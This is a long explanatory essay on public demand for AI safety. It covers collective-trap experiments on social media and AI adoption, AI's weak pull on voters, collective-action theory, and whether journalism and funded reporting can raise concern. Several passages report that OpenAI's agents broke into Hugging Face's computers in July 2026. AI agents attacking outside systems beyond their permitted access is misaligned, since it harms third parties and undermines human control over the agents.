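Donaldson's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave?* (2026) quotes $59 and $28 for TikTok, which are the figures from the 2023 draft of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. The researchers later revised them to $55 and $24.

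A student can demand money to leave TikTok and also pay to abolish it because the two questions compare TikTok with different things. Let U be the value of using TikTok while everyone else uses it, and N the value of staying off while everyone else uses it. Measure both against a world without TikTok, which counts as zero. The price of leaving alone is then

U − N

while the value of TikTok's existence to a user is just U. The average user would pay $24 to be rid of TikTok, so U is −$24. Since U − N is $55, N must be −$79. The average user loses $24 by being on TikTok with everyone else but would lose $79 by being the only one to leave, so using it is the better of two bad options. An economist who looked only at the $55 would conclude that TikTok benefits its users.

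Ninety-two percent of TikTok users wanted money to leave on their own, and 60% would have paid for everyone to leave, so at least 52% held both views. The averages therefore don't just reflect a split between students who love TikTok and students who hate it. For Instagram, the minimum overlap is 32%. The median Instagram user would have wanted about $10 to accept a shutdown, and so was not in a trap.

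Students might like the idea of banning any technology, so the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps such as Google Maps. Users put a lower value on everyone having maps than on having maps themselves, but the value stayed well above zero. A general dislike of phones or big technology companies may therefore explain part of the drop for social media, but not all of it.

When the researchers asked users who preferred a world without the platform why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out, which came up in 76% of answers about Instagram and 40% of answers about TikTok. A third of the TikTok answers mentioned addiction, which differs from fear of missing out because an addict might want to quit even if nobody else did.

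The experiment has several weaknesses. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused seem to have liked the platforms more. The mass shutdown never took place because the researchers didn't recruit the required two-thirds of students at a university. Instagram users had put the chance of their succeeding at about 45%, so most of them probably took the question seriously. Four weeks is also a short time, and some users may have wanted a break from TikTok rather than its abolition. Only 33% of TikTok users preferred a world without it when asked hypothetically, while 60% would pay for a shared month off.

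The second question bears on whether users could agree among themselves to leave. Even with other students leaving, the average TikTok user still wanted to be paid $39 to leave. A voluntary pact would tend to collapse because each member would be tempted to return. Only a rule that bound everybody would give these students what they said they wanted.

### Has anyone repeated it for AI?

No published experiment appears to have measured what chatbot users would pay for everyone to lose access. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It studied about 2,000 parents of teenagers, mostly in the United States, with some in Britain and Canada. Parents gave the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education in each of four scenarios, where 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used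 AI.

Parents offered $1.83 more for the subscription with each ten-percentage-point rise in the share of teenagers using AI. As that share rose from 20% to 80%, their offers increased by about $11, or more than 60%. The subscription was the same in every scenario, so the extra demand came from what other families were doing.

The researchers also told a random half of the parents about a field experiment in which pupils who had used AI without restrictions scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning once they lost access to it. Those parents came to believe that AI would damage such skills, but they offered almost exactly as much for the subscription as parents who hadn't heard about the experiment. However, 57% of them would prefer that no student was allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

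This is consistent with a trap, in which a parent who thinks AI harms learning still buys it so that their child doesn't fall behind. About a fifth of parents who wanted a ban but let their own child use AI gave reasons of that kind. In follow-up experiments, hearing that more teenagers used AI didn't make parents less keen on a ban or raise their opinion of AI's quality, which suggests that they weren't taking other families' use as a sign that AI was good.

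The result is weaker than the one for TikTok in two ways. The question about a ban was yes-or-no with no money attached, so it doesn't show how much parents would give up to get one. And without the warning about risk, most parents did not want a ban. The participants also came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and were buying for their children rather than themselves.

### How far does the comparison hold?

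It depends on what people use AI for. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a rash gets the same help whether or not the neighbours use one, so this use is more like using maps than using TikTok. People are most likely to be trapped into using AI where they compete for grades, jobs and promotions. If every applicant uses AI to polish a cover letter, none of them gains an advantage, but an applicant who refuses may look worse.

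AI could also hurt people by weakening the alternatives to it. *Braess's paradox of generative AI* (2025) models people who choose between asking an AI system and asking a human forum, which becomes more useful as more people join. In the model, when the AI company trains its system to maximise revenue, users can end up worse off than if the AI didn't exist. This is a mathematical proof that the outcome is possible, but it provides no evidence of how common it is.

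*Product market traps in social media*, a policy summary by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), points out that a company can increase demand for its product by making life worse for people who don't use it, without improving the product. Warnings that workers who ignore AI will lose their jobs to workers who use it could increase demand for AI in this way, whether or not they are true.

The study of parents suggests that companies and countries in the AI race also adopt AI quickly for fear of falling behind, despite deep concern about the risks. That is plausible and fits what several company leaders said in 2026, but an experiment on parents is not evidence of how governments or AI developers decide.

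### Don't people always complain about new technology?

A defender of racing could accept all this and reply that people often fear a technology and later value it. One example is in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans said such methods were against God's will. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through IVF, was born in Britain in July 1978. In polling that year, more than half of Americans said they would be willing to use IVF if they could not have a child otherwise. The polls asked different questions, but opinion had softened, and IVF has since become routine.

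IVF shows that early unease can be a poor guide to what people will want once they have seen the results. The same could well happen with AI tutors or AI diagnosis. But opinion of IVF changed after a healthy baby was born, and if the first attempts had gone badly, they would have harmed a few families and doctors could have stopped. People who fear superintelligence think a failure could be worldwide and permanent, leaving no chance to learn from the first attempt.

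Examples like IVF are also easier to remember than fears that proved correct. And experience hasn't always won people over. Students had used social media for years when Bursztyn and his colleagues found that many of them were willing to pay to be rid of it. Young Americans have also grown less hopeful about AI while using it more.

The reply also shifts from a claim about what people want now to a prediction that they will be glad of powerful AI once they have it. The prediction may be right, but a developer who relies on it concedes that people may not want powerful AI now, and so can no longer say that the public is asking for more.

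## Why does concern about AI not turn into votes by itself?

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly, but very few choose a candidate for that reason. In October 2026, weeks before the congressional elections, a New York Times/Siena poll asked voters to name the issue that mattered most to their vote. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). AI ranked joint 19th, while the economy came first with 22%.

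A poll on AI counts weak and strong opinions equally, but in an election each voter has to combine all their opinions into one choice of candidate.

### How much does AI matter to voters?

The share of people who treat AI as a priority ranges from almost none to about a third, depending on how pollsters ask. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Hashim and colleagues, 3% picked AI as the most important problem facing the country. When Gallup's *Most Important Problem* survey let people answer that question in their own words in October, 1% mentioned computers or technology. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 6% put AI among their top two issues. When AP-NORC asked about each issue separately in October, 35% called AI important to their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns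 Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

Asking people to name a single issue misses whatever they would have put second. It can also hide AI's influence, because a voter who says "cost of living" after a data centre raised her electricity bill doesn't count as an AI voter. Hashim and colleagues think AI affects votes partly by adding to worries about jobs, electricity bills and corruption.

Asking about each issue separately has the opposite problem because people can call every issue important. In the same AP-NORC poll, 85% said the economy was important to their vote. EconoTimes' *October Poll Finds Economy and Living Costs Nearly Tied for U.S. Midterms* (2026) points out that the poll didn't measure how much any issue affected a person's choice.

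Neither kind of question measures how many votes would change if a candidate took a different position on AI, which is what the candidate most needs to know. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) reports that voters are willing to vote against candidates over the issue. But voters can easily say so in a survey about AI, where food prices and health care aren't competing for their attention.

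AI does outrank some long-established issues. It came above crime, gun policy and racism in a New York Times/Siena poll of battleground states, and above education in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Hashim and colleagues call this remarkable for an issue that affected almost nobody's vote at the previous election. But fewer than 1% of the battleground voters named AI. In a sample of 1,000, that would be fewer than ten people, so the ranking could have changed if a few people had answered differently.

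Even people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe seldom make it a priority. In the survey that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25% thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and made AI a priority, so most of the 6% who prioritised AI must have had reasons other than extinction.

Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. Voters in the survey opposed banning automation in most industries, but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already had the most effect. Some people may also believe in the danger but doubt that any vote could prevent it.

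### Has AI become more important to voters since 2023?

The share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem has risen, but only slightly. A comment on *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, a page on the forecasting website Metaculus, notes that all technology issues together had stayed below 0.5% in Gallup's results for three years. They were still below 0.5% from May to July 2026, then reached 1% in October. For a sample of 1,000, the margin of error on a figure of 1% is about 0.6 points, so chance could explain much of the rise.

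Few other polls go back far enough to show a trend. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) covers 1,500 likely voters in closely fought congressional districts. It first offered AI as an answer in May 2026, when 1% chose it as the top priority for Congress. The polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI was quickly becoming an important issue for voters, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*.

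People seem to expect AI to matter more later. In a Public First poll of 15 countries that GZERO Media reported in June, slightly more than one person in three named the development of AI as a main concern over the coming five years, putting it ahead of immigration. Metaculus forecasters expected 11.7% of Americans to name AI or technology as the most important problem in January 2028. If they are right, AI will be about as prominent then as immigration was when one of the forecasters compared the two issues.

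### What could a small minority decide?

Philip Converse argued in 1964 that the public consists of many "issue publics". Each is a minority that follows one subject closely and holds firm views on it, while most other people barely notice the subject. On this account, the size of the majority worried about AI matters less to a candidate than the number of people who would change their vote over it.

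Suppose 3% of voters in a district decide on AI alone, and two-thirds of them back the candidate who promises stricter rules. The effect on that candidate's margin is

2 × s × (p − q)

where s is the share of voters who decide on AI, p is the share of those voters who back the candidate, and q is the share who would have backed the candidate anyway. The 2 is there because a voter who switches takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. If the AI voters would otherwise have split evenly, the margin moves by 2 × 3% × (2/3 − 1/2), or one percentage point. With 300,000 voters, the candidate gets 6,000 of the 9,000 AI votes instead of 4,500, and gains 3,000 votes on the opponent.

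A one-point shift toward a candidate would reverse any race they were going to lose by less than one point. In 2024, about six of the 435 House races were that close. Republicans won the House 220 seats to 215, and a one-point shift toward the Democrats in every district would have brought them to the edge of a majority.

The result is sensitive to both assumptions:

- **Fewer AI voters:** If only 0.5% of voters decide on AI, the margin moves by about 0.17 points, or 500 votes.
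- **Voters who already agree:** If two-thirds of the AI voters would have backed the candidate anyway, the margin doesn't move at all. This is a real possibility, because the Americans most worried about AI are already more likely to be Democrats.

A small group can have more influence in a primary, the election in which a party chooses its candidate, because far fewer people vote. Suppose half of those 9,000 AI voters belong to one party, and all 4,500 vote in its primary, where turnout is 60,000. They would make up 7.5% of the vote, and the same two-to-one split would move the margin by 2.5 points. In districts that one party always wins, its primary decides who gets the seat.

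Industry-backed groups argue that people don't hate AI enough to change their votes, and that safety groups are claiming credit for victories that had other explanations. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads Public First, a network of political committees that supports AI safety. He replies that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even when they are a small part of the electorate. Hashim and colleagues, who report both views, think the truth is somewhere in between.

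The industry groups are right about the typical voter, but Carson's point depends on a different group, the people whose concern about AI changes their vote. There would have to be enough of them to decide close races, and the national polls don't show whether there are.

Campaigns seem to think that concern about AI sways some voters. The Democrats' House campaign committee published guidance for its allies, which mentioned AI and data centres in almost half of the key battleground races, according to Hashim and colleagues. A campaign in a close race can take an issue seriously without proof that it will decide the result.

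### Gun policy and abortion

An issue can have political influence even if it ranks low among voters' concerns. Hashim and colleagues compare AI to gun policy and abortion, which have never been top-five issues for most voters but have enough single-issue supporters to swing elections. In Gallup's October 2026 most-important-problem survey, 1% of respondents named abortion, the same share as named computers and technology, and nobody mentioned guns.

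But beyond that 1%, many more voters care about abortion than about AI. In a Pew survey that autumn, 43% of Republican voters and 49% of Democratic voters called abortion very important to their vote, according to Voronoi's *U.S. Midterm* (2026). Campaigners on both issues have also spent decades building organisations that tell members how each politician voted. Most voters can guess a candidate's position on abortion from their party, but can't yet do that for AI. In July 2026, Pew Research Center found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party's AI policies.

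Gun policy also shows how an intense minority can defeat a large majority. In 2013, after a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Connecticut, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun buyers in polls. A bill to require the checks got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Many senators had more to fear from gun owners who would vote on that issue alone than from supporters of background checks who would not.

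AI safety advocates don't face an opposing group of voters like that. In polls, very few people say they want AI to go faster, and nothing suggests that many of them would vote on it. The strongest opposition comes from companies and investors, whose influence comes from money rather than votes. This makes Carson's strategy more promising than it would seem from the gun comparison alone, provided he can find enough committed voters.

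### Why can politicians ignore a majority?

The economist Mancur Olson gave one explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Each member of a large group benefits from a new law whether or not they helped pass it, and one person's help makes almost no difference, so most people leave the work to others. A few companies with a lot to lose have a much stronger reason to act.

Suppose a safety rule costs five AI companies $2 billion each and is worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans. The public gains $34 billion and the companies lose $10 billion, so the rule is worth having. But a company would spend $50 million on blocking the rule to avoid losing $2 billion, while few people would give up a weekend to campaign for a rule worth $100 to them.

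A purely selfish person has little reason to act politically even when her own life is at stake. Suppose she values her life at $10 million and believes a law would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The law is then worth $100,000 to her. If writing to her senator raises the chance of its passing by one in ten million, the letter is worth one cent to her.

But if she cares as much about every other American as about herself, the same letter is worth $3.4 million. People who campaign on extinction risk are therefore more likely to act from concern for others than from self-interest, and they may be a small minority of those who say they are worried.

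AI companies and their investors have organised much as Olson would predict. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate that spending with candidates. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reports that it raised $125 million to oppose candidates who favour regulation, and that it copied its approach from the cryptocurrency industry's successful 2024 campaign.

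Money tends to have more political influence when voters aren't following an issue. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied disputes over company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when the public showed little interest, partly because politicians relied on the managers' expertise. AI companies have a similar advantage, since they know far more about their unreleased models than any legislator does.

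Senior congressional staff didn't expect AI to matter much to voters in 2026. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them in April which three issues would matter most to voters, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI and data centres. Staff with that expectation have little reason to warn a politician against siding with a donor on AI.

The cryptocurrency industry's approach may work less well for AI. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* notes that only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency. Most voters could therefore ignore the subject the industry's lobbyists were working on, whereas AI is already in people's offices and schools. Voters could quickly start paying more attention once a candidate gives them a reason to connect those experiences with a law.

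People who worry about AI often can't connect its harms to what a particular legislator did. R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that voters can punish a legislator for a harm only if they notice it, link it to something the government did, and see how the legislator contributed. A programmer who loses her job to AI notices the harm, but she would struggle to trace it to a senator's vote on safety audits. If AI caused human extinction, no voters would be left to punish the people who failed to prevent it.

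Data centres fit Arnold's conditions much better. Residents can see the building and the electricity bill, and local officials vote in public on permits and tax breaks. EconoTimes reports that 72% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and that 30% of voters said data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress.

Even inattentive voters can constrain politicians. Arnold found that legislators also worry about opinions that an opponent could stir up later. A vote against AI safety standards might do a legislator no harm in 2026 but look terrible in an advertisement after an accident.

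### When does a law become possible?

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why some proposals suddenly succeed after years of neglect. He interviewed American officials and others who worked on health and transport policy, and concluded that three things have to come together:

1. **A problem** that officials feel they must deal with.
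2. **A policy** that specialists have already worked out.
3. **A political moment** that favours action, such as a change of government or of public mood.

Such moments are short, and Kingdon found that someone usually has to seize them. He called people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They may spend years promoting a solution while they wait for a problem to attach it to.

By late 2026, company leaders had described the problem in public and members of Congress had drafted bills. The political moment was less favourable, because President Trump opposed a slowdown and could veto a law. A commentator quoted by GZERO Media suggests watching for a politician who builds a new coalition around AI, as Trump did with trade in 2016 by drawing on anger over lost jobs.

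A sudden event can push a problem onto the political agenda. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents do this, and mass shootings have had the same effect. After a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, 55% of voters told Gallup (2022) that gun policy was extremely important to their vote, the same share as for the economy. Congress passed a gun law the next month. By October the figure had dropped to 38%, perhaps partly because of the law.

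Abortion held the public's attention for longer after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it in June 2022. AP-NORC (2025) found that 2% of Americans named abortion or women's rights as a top problem for the government in 2020, 16% in 2024 and 4% in December 2025. Many states immediately banned abortion after the ruling, and women kept encountering those bans long after the ruling had left the news. Jain notes that earlier polls had found that ending abortion rights was unpopular but hadn't shown how much it would hurt Republicans.

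The attack by OpenAI's agents on another company's computers in July 2026 had no comparable effect on voters' priorities, judging by Gallup's 1% in October. It alarmed people in the industry, but most voters lost nothing from it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the survey with Jain, worries that only a crisis will make voters treat AI as a priority. Advocates who rely on a crisis need one that is bad enough to frighten voters but mild enough to leave Congress time to act.

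## Can journalism create demand for safety?

Researchers have shown in randomised experiments that journalists can get people to think and talk about a subject. It is much less certain that reporting on AI can make people want safety measures enough to act. Most experiments on AI messages recorded what people said shortly after reading a headline or an article, rather than what they did later.

### What news coverage can change

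In autumn 1968, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the presidential election. They also measured how much attention the local news sources gave each issue. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw used the term agenda-setting for the effect of coverage on which issues people think are important, whether or not it changes their views on those issues.

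A correlation can't show whether coverage caused concern, since editors also cover what their readers already care about. In 1980 Shanto Iyengar and his colleagues avoided this problem by editing the news themselves. For a week, they showed residents of New Haven, Connecticut, what looked like ordinary evening newscasts. Some residents saw versions with extra stories about weaknesses in America's defences. Those residents moved defence from sixth to second in a ranking of eight national problems.

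Coverage seems to matter most for subjects that people can't observe for themselves. Harold Zucker found in 1978 that television coverage of pollution, drug abuse and energy tended to come before public concern about them, but coverage of prices, unemployment and crime did not. Few people would know that an AI system had escaped its developers' control unless a journalist told them, so reporting ought to influence fear of losing control of AI more than fear of losing a job.

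The best modern evidence comes from King, Schneer and White's 2017 paper *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*. They persuaded 48 mostly small American media outlets to let them decide when certain articles would appear. For each run, a small group of outlets agreed to write about one broad policy area, such as immigration or jobs. The researchers picked two similar weeks, chose at random which one would get the articles, and compared how much people discussed that policy area on Twitter in each.

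The articles produced 13,166 extra posts over the week, equal to about 62.7% of the posts on an ordinary day. This implies about 21,000 posts on an ordinary day, or 147,000 in a week, so discussion over the whole week rose by about 9%. That is a large effect for a few small outlets. The articles had a much smaller effect on opinion, with the balance in the posts moving about two percentage points towards their point of view.

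An experiment on Twitter posts is weak evidence about how people vote. Many of the extra posts may have come from people who already argued about politics online, and the researchers measured a single week. The policy areas were also familiar, and most people already had opinions about them. The outlets in each group published on the same subject at the same time, which competing newsrooms rarely arrange. Ten AI safety reporters at ten newspapers, each working on different stories, might have less effect than the experiment suggests.

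### Do warnings about extinction work?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of extinction risks, has tested whether real news items about AI raise awareness. It asked people to list the events most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, showed them an article or video, and asked again. According to *Paper summary*, the item counted as raising awareness if a participant added AI to the list or moved it higher.

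By that measure, an article from The Economist raised awareness in 52% of participants, according to *AI x-risk in the news*. Items from CNN, CNBC and Time did so in 48%, and items from Fox News in about 30%. Average concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 1.3 points for the CNBC and Time items and by less than a point for those from Fox. This may be because people respond more to outlets they trust, as the Observatory suggested, but the items also differed in content, so the test can't separate the effect of the outlet from that of the story.

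These percentages probably overstate an article's effect. Someone who has just read that AI might kill everyone will naturally mention AI when the next question is about extinction, even if the article didn't convince them. An earlier study by the Observatory, in the United States and the Netherlands, found that warnings did not increase support for military involvement in AI, which is reassuring because some people fear that warnings will make the public want the military to take charge of it.

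Existential Risk Observatory's tracking suggests that little of this effect reaches the whole population. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the share of Americans who listed AI, unprompted, among their top three causes of extinction. It was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024. Coverage was intense between April 2023 and April 2024, and the heads of the main AI companies publicly warned about extinction. If one article permanently made half its readers more aware, the national figure should have risen by more than three points that year. Either few people read such articles or most readers soon forgot them.

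Critics of extinction warnings worry that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography, and that this suits the companies responsible. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, depending on their group. A control group saw none.

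In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third, the rise was 0.25 points. Each is 6–7% of the scale's range, which is modest but reasonable for five headlines.

Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, which came closest to supporting the critics, people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for having tested dozens of hypotheses, some of which could look significant by chance. The larger third experiment found no such drop. In every group of that experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

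The participants came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and answered questions right after reading. Hoes and Gilardi report no later follow-up, so it is unclear whether the small rise in concern about catastrophe lasted.

Their result also concerns individual readers, while the critics' argument is partly about institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but a newspaper with one AI reporter has to choose which story to run, and a legislature has to choose which hearing to hold. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

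*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper co-written by the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about extinction had the least. This fits the earlier finding that few voters who expect extinction make AI a priority. But people who say a message makes them want to act may not do so, and people recruited by messages about jobs may want their jobs protected but have no view on testing AI models.

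### Did the Hugging Face break-in change opinion?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Safety advocates had long predicted this kind of event, and journalists covered it heavily. If news can make people fear losing control of AI, this story should have done so.

Several measures of concern rose around that time. After the summer, 34% of Existential Risk Observatory's respondents listed AI as a cause of extinction, up from 24% in December 2025. Concern also rose in responses to Pew's October question about AI's pace and Gallup's question about the country's top problem.

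The Observatory suggests that the "rogue AI summer" and its coverage caused the rise, but presents this as a personal view. Each of the two surveys had only about 300 respondents. If the samples were random, the margin of error on the ten-point rise would be about seven points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But the respondents came from Prolific, where people answer many academic surveys, some of them about AI. They may have become more aware than other Americans for that reason alone.

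A bigger problem is that none of these polls compared people just before the news with people just after it. Between December and the autumn, Americans also heard about much more capable models, company leaders asking for a slower pace and the president calling their warnings a hoax. Any of these could have moved opinion. A pollster already interviewing people when the story broke could have compared answers from the day before with answers from the day after. Asking respondents whether they had heard of the attack would also have helped, although people who follow the news differ from people who don't.

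The clearest effect was on people inside the industry, such as Amodei. He could understand the attack without news coverage, but the public had to hear of it before he could use it as an argument for slowing down.

### Paying for more reporters

Some donors who worry about AI think there is too little good reporting on it. Their main project is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which began in 2022. It is named after Ida Tarbell, whose magazine series on John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil began in 1902 and helped turn the public against the company. The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911.

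The center's largest programme is a one-year fellowship. According to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, fellows spend three months learning about AI and journalism, then nine months as full-time reporters in a newsroom. Most earn between $75,000 and $120,000, depending on experience and city, and senior fellows can earn up to $135,000. Past hosts include CBS News, Time and MIT Technology Review. The fellowship gives newsrooms that are short of money a trained specialist and helps young reporters enter a shrinking profession.

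The center also makes grants. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that the center had pledged $10 million in grants by the end of 2027. Its grants over the previous four years totaled about $400,000, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. The first grant from the new fund, $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make for the American public broadcaster NPR. Another $250,000 will help NPR cover AI's connections to money and political power.

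Tarbell also publishes Transformer, an AI policy newsletter for people who already follow the subject, in which Hashim and his colleagues analysed the midterm elections and the AI bills before Congress. Its stories will reach few undecided voters unless a larger outlet picks them up, so it is unlikely to create mass demand for safety. But they can reach a congressional aide who is drafting a bill, and so may help influence how lawmakers respond to the demand that already exists.

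The available evidence on Tarbell covers the quality of its reporters but not their effect on readers. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, part of a database of AI safety grants, includes comments from donors. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote that Tarbell's journalists were often less experienced than their colleagues but asked better questions and made fewer factual errors. Mowshowitz, who comments on AI for a living, was less sure that AI journalism needed more investment, because he never runs out of reporting to write about.

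Mowshowitz's doubt bears on whether public concern can be turned into demand for safety. By late 2026 AI was one of the most heavily covered subjects in the news, yet hardly anyone named it as the country's main problem. If most existing stories treat AI as a business or a product, more stories may have less effect than agenda-setting research suggests. Tarbell's money could still help by giving journalists time for different stories. Investigating an AI company's safety record takes months, and a newsroom can't easily fund that with the income from a product review.

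### Books, films and videos

Books have occasionally changed the law quickly. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, about Chicago's meatpacking plants, appeared in February 1906, and Congress passed a meat inspection law that June. Sinclair had wanted readers to sympathise with the workers, but they were more upset about what was in their meat, and the law protected consumers rather than workers.

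The best-known recent book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop anyone from building one. It became a bestseller, but even a book that sold half a million copies in the United States would directly reach only about one adult in 500. Most of the book's influence has to come through interviews, reviews and the particular people who read it.

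*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard University event about the book in March 2026. The event included a talk, a discussion between two sides and questions from the audience, and 89 people answered the survey both before and after it. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad was 70%, assuming companies could carry on largely unimpeded, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. These people were interested enough in the book to attend an event about it, so their answers don't show how an average reader would respond.

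Films reach far more people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* lists several that it credits with mobilising the public, including *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), about climate change, and *The Day After* (1983), a television drama about nuclear war. About 100 million Americans watched the drama, but the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that it changed people's opinions only modestly. President Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". His reaction may have mattered more than the small shift in public opinion, because he had authority over nuclear weapons.

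Online video is cheaper, and donors have tried to work out how much attention it buys. Manifund's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, by Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, compares channels using this formula:

(minutes watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) / dollars spent

Minutes watched and dollars spent are fairly easy to find. The other three terms are judgements of how valuable it is to reach a channel's viewers ("audience"), how well the message comes across ("fidelity"), and how close it is to what the evaluators think people should hear ("alignment").

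The judgements can easily decide the ranking. Suppose one channel gets 200 minutes of viewing per dollar and scores 0.5 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 0.8 for alignment. That leaves it with 40 adjusted minutes per dollar, so it ranks below a channel that gets only 60 minutes but scores 1 on everything. Costs also matter a great deal. Rational Animations, which makes elaborate cartoons about AI and other subjects, spent more than all the other channels combined and came eighth.

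Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* cites an average of about 120 minutes of viewing per dollar in its case for a training programme for 20 new creators. At that rate, an hour of viewing costs 50 cents, and an hour for every American adult would cost about $130 million, roughly what the industry's super PAC Leading the Future raised for the midterms.

Nobody could reach every adult at that price. The cheapest people to reach are those who already look for videos about AI, and each additional viewer would be less interested than the last. The average also comes from channels that already have an audience. Most new creators don't find one, so a fellowship would probably buy less attention per dollar than those channels did.

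*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* accepts the three quality ratings but argues that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. The cost per action depends on how many viewers act. If one in 1,000 people who watched for an hour then called a member of Congress, each call would cost $500. If one in 100,000 did, each call would cost $50,000. Video would be a bargain in the first case and a waste in the second, but both are consistent with the published estimates.

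### Do donors compromise the reporting?

In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC. OpenAI objected to who had paid for the story, not to its content. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and one of Tarbell's donors was the Future of Life Institute, which the story mentioned. NBC added a note disclosing the connection.

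NBC should have disclosed the connection from the start, but the Future of Life Institute is a small donor to Tarbell. According to Manifund, it has given $150,000 out of about $26 million, or 0.6%. Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has given 89%. Tani describes Coefficient Giving as having ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. A sceptical reader of a Tarbell-funded story about OpenAI has more reason to ask about Coefficient Giving than about the institute.

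Tarbell replies that it keeps donors away from the journalism. Abu-Fadel reports that its executive director, Cillian Crosson, described two firewalls, one between the donors and the center and another between the center and the newsrooms it funds. Fellows work under their newsroom's editors, and Tarbell doesn't assign or approve stories. It names everyone who gives more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Tarbell told the Washington Examiner that it had no editorial control (*Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*), and it promises on its website to judge applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment".

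Some evidence supports this. Tani, who is sceptical of the arrangement, writes that fellows have produced real scoops, and that some of their work was positive about AI or critical of Anthropic. Roose said that Tarbell didn't interfere when it worked with Newton's newsletter, Platformer, although he now benefits from its money.

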